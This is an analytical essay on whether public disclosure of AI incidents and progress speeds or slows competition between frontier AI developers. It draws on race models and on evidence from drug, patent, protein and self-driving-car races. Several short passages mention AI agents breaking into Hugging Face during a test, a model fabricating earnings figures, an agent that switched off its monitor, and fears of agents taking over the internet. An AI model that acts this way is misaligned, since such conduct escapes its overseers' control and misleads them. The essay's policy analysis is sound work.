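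Accurate information about a rival's progress can speed up a race. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, showing publicly that it was slightly ahead of the United States. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but now he did. One American launch failed in December, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without provoking a race.

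These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations. Both sides in the Cold War also had many other reasons to build missiles.

For AI, the model suggests that a warning is most likely to speed up competitors close behind and least likely to speed up those with no hope of catching up. In the laboratory, Fernández Domingos and Han also linked falling behind to unsafe choices, although the association was barely statistically significant.

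### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software with companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft. It started the project because of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave its partners access to the model but did not release it to the public.

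This was a public warning of the kind that Ding studies, but it revealed more. Ding notes that Anthropic published summaries of the model's test results alongside the warning, so competitors did not have to guess how advanced the model was. Anthropic shared the details of unrepaired flaws more privately, which kept them from attackers but did not hide its progress from competitors. Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, was even a partner in the defence.

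OpenAI responded publicly within two weeks, expanding a programme on 14 April that gives trusted people access to its models for cyber defence. On a podcast later that month, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). By June, sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

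The public evidence can't show that this sequence was pursuit, although it looks like it. OpenAI had been running its access programme since February, and giving defenders more access is different from speeding up research. GPT-5.5 might also have reached the same level without any warning. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up at a time when AI was already improving rapidly at cybersecurity.

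Competitors also had an earlier source of information. According to *Anthropic Myth(OS)* (2026), a briefing on the episode, about 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents became visible by accident on 26 March, and Fortune reported on the new model. If OpenAI did speed up in April, it could have been reacting to the leak. Settling this would require OpenAI's training schedules from before and after both events. Researchers could instead study many announcements at once, as economists have done in drug and patent races.

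In Ding's model, proof of a danger makes the rival more cautious. But Altman's remark suggests that a rival may dismiss the danger as marketing and still believe that the laboratory has made progress, which would produce the most dangerous response. If the rival in Ding's example ignored the extra cost $h$, it would gain from accelerating whenever it put the chance of facing an advanced laboratory above 30%. At a return of 4, it would then pursue the laboratory after every warning, compared with 61% of warnings if it took the danger seriously. Altman may also have doubted that Mythos was much of an advance, in which case he had less reason to hurry.

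### A rumour and the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI has said news about a rival helped trigger one of its projects, though the news was about mathematics, not a danger. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The question of whether their solutions can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics.

On 1 September 2026, researchers at OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of these problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the rumours and a jump in the performance of a new internal model led the company to try that model on all the open problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also dates the start of the effort to 1 September.

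OpenAI's agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. The company then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, roughly 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group with about 10,000 agents working at once proved that the solutions can break down.

The rumour, about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was wrong. They had solved a version of the problem without viscosity, not Navier–Stokes itself. OpenAI learned this only after it had finished its own proof and contacted them to offer a joint announcement. Like the United States in the missile race, it had responded to a lead that was smaller than it thought. Secrecy can also lead competitors to overestimate each other, which is an argument for accurate disclosure.

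OpenAI's own account is good evidence that a developer can redirect a large amount of computing power within days of hearing about a rival. It is less clear how much the rumour mattered, because the new model gave OpenAI a separate reason to try famous problems. According to Buckmaster, as reported by Scientific American, OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and changed its focus after learning of the pair's work.

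The episode is weak evidence about safety. No one had warned of a danger, and OpenAI says it kept the same strict safeguards as in its other tests of frontier models. It used a model it was already training, and nothing suggests that the rumour led it to train a more powerful one sooner. Finishing first also matters unusually much in mathematics, because most of the credit for a proof goes to whoever does. A developer might respond less strongly to news about a rival's product if it could still win customers by releasing its own second.

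### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

In November 2026 Anthropic said it was withholding evidence because of the risk of helping competitors. METR had been studying how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

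METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

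Under this arrangement, METR saw confidential evidence that competitors could not, and the public learned the result from a summary. The drawback was that readers had to rely on METR's judgement. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence missing from the summary had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

The redactions could stop competitors from copying Anthropic's methods, but they couldn't hide its progress. The Associated Press reported the faster pace the day METR published its assessment, in a story that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Four days later, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the assessment had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. In Ding's model, such news is enough to cause pursuit. Some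 of it may not have been new to competitors, though, since Mowshowitz thought it matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying.

Anthropic's explanation is evidence that a leading developer takes pursuit by rivals seriously, or at least considers it a respectable reason for secrecy. But any company wants to protect its methods, and the same explanation could be used to withhold evidence that was merely embarrassing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold when they were assessed in July. Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing that criticism, which counts against the suspicion that it was hiding embarrassing evidence.

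Nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether the missing evidence would have helped a competitor. METR's staff could judge whether a method looked useful, but they couldn't know whether other developers had already found it.

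## What disclosure did to races in drugs, patents, science and self-driving cars

There have been too few public warnings about AI to test Ding's model of how rivals respond. But researchers have followed thousands of projects by drug companies, inventors and scientists, who also race to be first. These races resemble AI development more than aviation or nuclear power do, because coming first can bring a patent, a market or most of the credit.

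### When a rival's drug fails

A company that hears of a competitor's failed drug trial learns that it may have one fewer rival. If the two drugs work the same way, it also learns that its own drug is less likely to succeed.

Suppose a company has to spend another 20 to finish a trial. Its drug has a 30% chance of success and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, so the company expects to gain 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 by continuing. A rival's drug for the same disease then fails, which raises the value of success to 120. If the rival's drug worked differently, the company's chance is still 30%, and continuing is now worth 16. If it worked the same way, its failure might lower the company's chance to 15%. Continuing would then be worth −2, and the company should stop.

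Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured how drug companies respond when a competitor's project fails. The study covered about 10,600 projects in phase II trials from 1997 to 2014, each testing one drug against one disease. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger compared projects in the six months after a competitor's failure with projects of the same age and disease area that had no such recent news.

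| What the failed drug had in common with the company's own | Change in the rate at which companies abandoned their project |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same biological mechanism | +109% |
| Same mechanism, different disease | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

Companies abandoned about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so most projects continued even when that rate doubled. Where few companies were working on a disease, a company became less likely to abandon its project after a rival's drug with a different mechanism failed, presumably because it had more to gain from the rival's departure.

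In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of a drug with the same mechanism and gave Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb also closed three trials of its own.

Two drugs based on the same mistaken idea might fail around the same time without either company learning from the other. Krieger found similar results among projects too young to have finished their own trials, which makes this explanation less likely. Companies were also no more likely to abandon projects in the months before a rival's announcement.

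Krieger roughly estimates that learning from rivals accounted for about 5% of all abandoned projects and redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. But the prospect of learning from others may attract companies to a race. Companies with more than five competitors using the same mechanism were about 24% more likely to abandon a project at any given time. Krieger interprets this to mean that they were willing to start weaker projects because they expected to learn early from rivals' results whether to stop.

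Companies that already knew a lot about their own drug also responded little to news of failure. Those with a drug in phase III, the last stage of trials, showed no response when a competitor's drug failed in phase II. An AI developer that has tested its model for months may likewise give little weight to a rival's problem with an early version.

### Making drug companies publish their results

Krieger studied failures that companies announced in varying ways and detail. A 2007 US law went further by requiring companies to publish detailed results of clinical trials, including unsuccessful ones. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared drug projects that competitors had known more about before the law with projects they had known less about. It found that after the law passed, companies suspended more of their current projects and started fewer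 new ones, mainly because they learned from each other's failures. Companies short of money responded more strongly.

According to a summary by PHBS, the business school where one of the researchers works, the industry's innovations became better overall but fewer. This is a rare case in which compulsory disclosure seems to have slowed competitors down, but they slowed down because they could see that some projects would probably fail. Dropping such projects doesn't necessarily lead a company to test its other drugs more carefully.

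Drug companies also don't reliably respond to competitors' disclosures by disclosing more themselves. Capkun, Lou and colleagues found in *Do Firms Respond to Peer Disclosures?* that firms are less likely to publish their own trial results when more results from closely related trials are already public. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* found that a firm becomes 13% less likely to report its results after regulators approve a competitor's drug. If AI developers behaved the same way, one company's disclosures would not lead the others to disclose, and sharing incident reports would do little to assure them of each other's caution.

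### Publishing patents earlier

A patent application describes something that works, so competitors who read it get good news about a technology. Before November 2000, an inventor could keep a US application secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, though inventors who sought no protection abroad could opt out. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

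*Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a US rule that made patent applications public earlier stopped people from inventing the same thing twice. The researchers measured duplication by counting how often a patent later led an examiner to reject someone else's claim as obvious or not new. Their main comparison used about 17,000 patents filed within a month before or after the rule changed. Patents under the new rule blocked roughly 10% to 13% fewer later claims in the United States. Across all their methods, which included European data, the fall was between about 3% and 14%. They found no significant change among patents whose inventors had opted out of early publication, once they compared these with similar older patents.

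Some inventors valued secrecy enough to rush to file before the change. Nintendo filed 33 applications in the two months around it, 29 of them on the last day before it took effect.

A fall in blocked claims doesn't prove that researchers stopped duplicating each other's work. Lawyers may have read the published applications and written claims to avoid them, while researchers duplicated as much work as before. Lück and colleagues accept this possibility, and saw no drop in research spending or in the number of patents.

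Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied how competitors used the information. Their sample was 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a European "twin" for the same invention. Because Europe already published applications after 18 months, the twins indicate what would have happened without the American change.

Later inventors cited the US patents sooner, and 14.7% more over ten years. Very similar patents became less alike, apparently because close rivals used the disclosed information to avoid each other. Distantly related patents became more alike, and inventors in neighbouring fields seem to have used the information to enter the field.

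Earlier publication therefore reduced some direct competition over the same inventions without slowing research. Hegde and colleagues estimate that US patenting rose by 6.2%. They also found that firms raised research spending by about 4% more where the law brought forward publication of their kinds of patents by an extra 16 months. The evidence for these increases is weaker than the evidence on citations, because the comparison with European twins can't show how much a firm would otherwise have spent on research. If the results carry over to AI, publishing how a model reached a new ability would spread the ability faster, even if some developers then chose different projects.

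Publication can also reduce racing by speeding up licensing. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that the new rule brought licensing deals in the biomedical industry forward by about 10 months on average. A company that can license an invention has less reason to rush to develop its own version.

However, inventors disclose in return for legal protection, and an AI developer gets nothing comparable for an incident report. If rivals learn from the report how to build a better agent, the developer can't charge them for it. The size of the prize also affects disclosure. In Kim and Poggi's model (*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, 2025), firms that make a breakthrough partway through a race must decide whether to reveal it. If the reward for winning is too large, they keep it secret, which slows innovation as a whole.

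### Racing to solve a protein's structure

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets more of the credit. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied these races in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). They used the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that records when a team collected its data, when it submitted the structure, and how well the structure fits the data.

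Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how important its structure would be. The most promising structures attracted the most competing teams. Those teams finished faster and produced lower-quality structures.

Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins are simply harder to study well. They looked at scientists in large publicly funded projects, whose job was to solve many structures and who depended less on publishing first. For these scientists, a structure's importance was less strongly linked to haste or poor quality, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the decline in quality.

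The study isolates the tradeoff between speed and care better than any available study of AI, because the Protein Data Bank measures quality the same way for every team. It also shows that people can race without news about a particular rival. A biologist can see that a protein matters for medicine and guess that others are working on it. Similarly, AI developers know without reading any incident reports that their competitors want to build better coding agents, so keeping such reports secret would leave most of the pressure to race in place.

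Some of the pressure to race may come from overestimating how much the losers lose. In *Scooped!*, a separate study of the same field, Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race still usually published their work and received only about a fifth fewer citations than the winners. The structural biologists they surveyed expected to lose much more. Accurate information about the losses from finishing second might therefore reduce the pressure to race, even if it doesn't show who is ahead. For an AI developer, such information might include how many customers its competitors kept after it released a better model.

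### Announcing progress to discourage a rival

Companies sometimes reveal progress on purpose. In *Strategic Disclosure in R&D Races*, Ding, Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study research milestones that show competitors both that the technology is feasible and that the company that reached the milestone has a bigger lead. Feasibility encourages a competitor to continue, while the bigger lead discourages it. Ding and colleagues find that firms announce a milestone when the discouraging effect is stronger.

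An invented example shows how close the balance can be. Suppose a rival must spend 3 to stay in a race for a prize worth 20. The rival thinks the technology has a 40% chance of working and, if it works, gives itself a 50% chance of winning. Its expected winnings are 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 = 4, more than the 3 it must spend, so it stays. The leader then announces a milestone that raises the chance that the technology works to 80%.

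| Rival's chance of winning after the announcement | Value of staying in, before the cost of 3 | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.4 | Gives up |
| 25% | 4 | Stays, no keener than before |
| 40% | 6.4 | Stays, with more to gain |

A leader who knows these numbers would announce the milestone in the first row but not in the last. Voluntary announcements are therefore a misleading sample. Researchers who looked only at those might conclude that news of progress usually discourages competitors, because companies had withheld the news that would spur competitors on. A law requiring companies to disclose every milestone would make that news public too.

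Drug companies seem to respond similarly to a competitor's strength. Clinical trial data suggest that they invest less in a disease area after a strong rival starts an early trial there, and more after a weak one does.

Frontier AI looks more like the last row of the table. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that a competitor can catch up within months and so has little reason to leave the race. AI developers may also announce progress for other reasons, such as attracting customers and investors, even when doing so makes competitors work harder.

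Disclosure may also make no difference when competition is extreme. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff et al.) models firms that each have private information about a risky project and compete to invest first. If the firms are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, they compete away all the profit, however much they disclose. If some firms disclose more than others, a policy that pushes all of them to disclose more can make matters worse, especially when competition is severe.

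### Crash reports for self-driving cars

The case of self-driving cars is the closest to the proposal for AI, because companies racing to put a new kind of AI system into public use had to report its accidents. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order also covered the more serious crashes involving advanced driver assistance systems, which a human has to supervise.

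Companies had one day after learning of a serious crash to report it, and ten days to send an update. Serious crashes included any that sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian. Operators of self-driving cars reported minor crashes monthly. NHTSA publishes the data with the companies' names. But a company can ask it to withhold the crash description, as Tesla has done, and competitors can then see that a car crashed but not why.

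NHTSA made small changes to the order in August 2021 and extended it in 2023. In June 2025 it loosened the rules. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and no longer have to report some less serious ones.

Companies reported crashes and made repairs, but they kept expanding. In June 2022 a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, crashed while turning left in San Francisco. Cruise changed the software in 80 cars and filed a recall. By the end of the year it had started services in Phoenix and Austin. In March 2023 one of its cars ran into the back of a bus, and Cruise updated 300 cars.

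In August 2023 California let Cruise and its main competitor, Waymo, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over city officials' objections. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city, and Cruise agreed. This slowed Cruise, but the DMV controlled its permit, and the crash would have become public even without a reporting rule. There is no clear case from this period of a company delaying its expansion because of a competitor's report.

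### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the kind of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first written report to NHTSA. The next day, Cruise staff played a video of the crash in meetings with officials but did not describe what happened after the first impact. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had already known about the dragging. Some of the staff had intended to show officials the dragging on video instead of describing it, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the whole video. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it only the part before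 the car moved again, which Cruise disputed.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it paid another $500,000 after admitting in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. That December, General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage than the fines, but it is hard to say how much of that penalty was for the accident and how much for hiding part of it. General Motors also had other reasons to leave, including the cost of competing.

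Waymo kept growing, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to about 100,000 by August. Cruise and Waymo had similar technology and competed for the same passengers, and in Krieger's data rivals most often give up after a failure under those conditions. But Waymo had its own long driving record to judge by, and it could see the dragging and the incomplete report as Cruise's own mistakes. With a strong competitor gone, it also had more passengers to win. Waymo may have become more careful as it expanded, but ride numbers don't measure caution.

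The case is good evidence that a regulator with power over permits can ruin a company that conceals information, but weak evidence that accident reports slow a race. The most serious report of the period stopped the company that had the accident, while its main rival doubled its business within a few months.

### What kind of news an AI incident carries

Drug companies abandon projects when they learn that an approach doesn't work, whereas inventors build on a published patent because it shows that an approach works. News of success discourages competitors mainly when the leader seems too far ahead to catch.

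An AI incident can be both good and bad news about a developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had failed to contain them, but the agents had succeeded at a difficult attack. A competitor could reasonably respond by securing its own tests and trying harder to match the model. The report that another OpenAI model had made up earnings figures was closer to purely bad news, because it suggested that the model was unreliable. That might reassure a competitor that it was not far behind, or encourage it to try to overtake OpenAI.

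Readers may also disagree about which kind of news a report contains. If it describes an agent that switched off its monitor, a safety team might see a weakness to repair, while the head of research might see evidence that longer training produces more resourceful agents.

Even unmistakable bad news might slow AI developers less than it slows drug companies. A company that learns its drug's mechanism doesn't work can rarely fix the problem, so it stops the trial. A developer that reads about a failed safeguard can usually repair its own and carry on, as the developers with the faulty test set-up did in the summer of 2026. To have the same effect as a failed drug trial, an incident report would have to persuade other developers that the next model itself isn't worth building yet.

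## When seeing a rival's progress makes slowing down possible

A developer may decide that its next model isn't worth building yet but build it anyway because it expects its competitors to build theirs. In a stag hunt, it would hold back if it were confident enough that its competitors would too, so it needs a way to see whether they are holding back. How much it needs to see, and how quickly, depends on how dangerous the race is and how much the competitors trust each other.

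### Racing ahead of safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each choose, at any moment, a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is its total past progress. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed $g$, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions advance. The hazard rate is then $\lambda$, the probability per year of a disaster given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate $\beta$.

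Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.3 and $g$ is 0.5, and that the firms discount future profits at a rate $r$ of 30% a year. If both race, their profits grow by 20% a year ($\alpha-\beta$) until disaster strikes. If both advance only as fast as safety does, which is called pacing, their profits grow by 10% a year without any danger. When the hazard above the threshold is constant, the two courses are worth this many years of current profit to each firm:

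$$\text{racing: } \frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad \text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

Pacing is worth 5 years of profit. Racing is worth 6.7 years if the hazard rate is 0.05 and 4 years if it is 0.15. The two are equal when

$$\lambda=(1-g)(\alpha-\beta),$$

which is 0.10 with these numbers, or slightly less than a 10% chance of disaster each year.

Pacing can give both firms a better payoff without being an equilibrium, where neither firm gains by changing course alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both sides would prefer to slow down together, but both race. In this model, pacing does become an equilibrium at the same hazard rate, because each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. A firm that breaks away can't build a lead before its rival responds, so its choice is between pacing together and racing together.

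Racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard rate is much higher:

| Hazard rate in the example | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing only |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The upper limit is $(1-g)\alpha$. By slowing down alone, a firm that is slightly ahead can keep the frontier safe until its rival catches up. This cuts its profit growth by 25 percentage points a year, so if the rival never slows, it is worth doing only when the hazard rate is above 0.25. If the rival slows too, the firm avoids the damage from the rival's progress, and its profit growth falls by only 10 points.

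Between the two limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader at the safety threshold slows down while its rival races to catch up. If the rival slows once it has caught up, both stay safe permanently. If it keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. The rival races in both cases until it catches up, so until then the leader can't tell from the rival's speed which case it is in.

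A leader that paces in this way gives up its lead. It also has little reason to start if safety is too far behind, because a pause doesn't remove the danger from what it has already built. It would have to stop growing and still risk a disaster until safety caught up. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before capabilities are far ahead of safety.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

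AI companies develop and use systems that the public hasn't seen. Fudenberg and Koh include this in their model by assuming that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its system. A firm can then race in secret during the delay, and it keeps that lead even if its rival discovers the deception and starts racing too.

With the numbers above and a hazard rate of 0.15, their formula makes breaking away worth $10-6e^{-0.1L}$ years of profit, where $L$ is the delay in years before the rival notices. This comes to 4 if the rival notices at once, 4.6 after a one-year delay and 5.1 after two years. Pacing is worth 5, so it survives only if the delay is shorter than about 1.8 years. If the hazard rate is 0.12, that limit falls to about eight months. If the danger is so great that a firm wouldn't race even against a rival that always races, pacing can survive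 any delay.

The delays between building a model and releasing it are long enough to mislead rivals about a developer's progress. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published measurements of its models, including three unreleased ones from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the data. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, so a competitor that judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated it.

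The version with delays assumes that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. The summer's incidents contradict the second assumption, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If internal models can cause disasters, a firm that races in secret bears some of the risk sooner, which should make cheating a little less attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company and track its research. Competitors need to learn only how fast the company is moving, not its methods. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic gave competitors roughly that information.

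### How faster detection can backfire

A shorter delay doesn't always help. In their July paper *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, so it disappears when both have stopped. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay. If both are known to be willing to stop, quick detection helps. If detection is slow, they may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for too long before its rival noticed and stopped too.

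The trouble begins when each firm suspects that the other would never stop under any circumstances. In their numerical example, racing is extremely dangerous: if time is measured in years, a disaster is 63% likely within the first year. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. Their formulas then give these values, in years of current profit:

| Average time to notice a stop | Stop on an agreed date | Keep racing until the rival has visibly stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
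|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

The values for stopping on an agreed date and for waiting to see the rival stop both assume that a rival willing to stop will do so on that date.

When detection takes four years, a firm does best by keeping to the agreed date, because waiting for proof would mean years of extra danger. When detection takes one year, waiting adds little enough danger to be the better choice, so each firm waits for the other. Neither wants to stop first, because that is worse for it than racing, so both race until disaster strikes. Stopping first becomes better than racing forever only when detection takes three months. One firm can then stop and the other can follow. Even so, the paper's result allows up to about a 56% chance that two willing firms never stop.

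The problem comes from mistrust. If each firm thought there was a 50% chance that the other was willing to stop, stopping first would be worth more than racing forever at all three speeds of detection. Candid incident reports could build trust. They don't show how fast a company is moving, but a company that regularly admits its failures and describes costly repairs gives its rivals a weak reason to think it would also honour an agreement.

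### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader that doesn't trust its rival might offer it something in exchange for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states competing to reach a decisive breakthrough in AI, where research sometimes causes failures that hurt both. Under the deal it studies, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either breaks the deal, both go back to competing.

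The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first, while the laggard receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Failures also become rarer, because only the leader is experimenting and the laggard doesn't repeat the leader's mistakes.

Sharing discoveries can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race when paying it money fails. If the leader only pays money, the gap between them grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again.

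However, the gap has to be the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader isn't worried enough to share. Reducing the penalty for losing the race can also prevent the deal, because the leader then has less to fear from competition. When Stafford and Trager cut that penalty from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader refused to share at any gap.

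The deal can work even if one side can't check on the other. A laggard might do research secretly while continuing to receive the leader's discoveries, but secret research costs money and risks a failure that would expose it. If the breakthrough is probably far off, cheating may not be worthwhile. A leader might also hide its discoveries. To limit this, the two sides can agree that the leader will share something on fixed dates. But if the leader is unlucky and finds nothing new for a long time, the laggard may catch up, and the leader will have nothing left to share. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so the deal collapses.

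Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without them, including several that could have built them within a decade, objected that they were getting nothing in return. The final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them, though alliances and security guarantees also explain this restraint. The evidence on the effects of sharing civilian technology is mixed. Some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, but one of them also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

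The nuclear comparison is weaker for AI companies. A country can run nuclear power stations without building a bomb, but a company that gave up frontier research would lose most of what attracts its customers and investors. The leading developers are also close together, and a laggard that is close behind would rather try to overtake. A leader could include lessons from incidents in what it offers a laggard for holding back, since they help the laggard use the technology safely, but they are unlikely to be valuable enough to persuade it on their own.

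### From testing each other's models to a call for pacing

AI companies began with a much smaller exchange. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results that August. Running its own tests gave each company better assurance about how its rival's models behaved than reading the rival's report would have. But the models were already on the market, so the exchange did not show how far either company had got with its next ones.

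A year later, in September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more ambitious request in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He asked developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up, because AI was speeding up AI development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet, and said every frontier developer should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

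This is the clearest case of one company's incident leading the head of another to argue for a slower race. It supports the idea that incidents can reduce racing by convincing developers that the danger is greater than they thought. But in his essay, Amodei called for developers to slow down together and did not commit Anthropic to building models more slowly by itself. METR found that the company was still improving its models unusually fast in October.

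Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
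- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

The evaluators matter most for assurance because they could see hidden models and report on both incidents and pace. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

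Both leaders and employees of AI companies supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, and note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but he was more suspicious, pointing out that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He doubted that the industry should regulate itself.

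Karpf's objection matters even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader instead waits while the follower catches up. The leader would prefer an agreement that kept every company in its current position, but a company in third place might reasonably refuse to sign it.

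In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. A law could reduce the need for trust between companies, because a regulator would punish a company that broke the speed limit and its rivals would not have to respond by racing.

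### Measuring pace by perplexity

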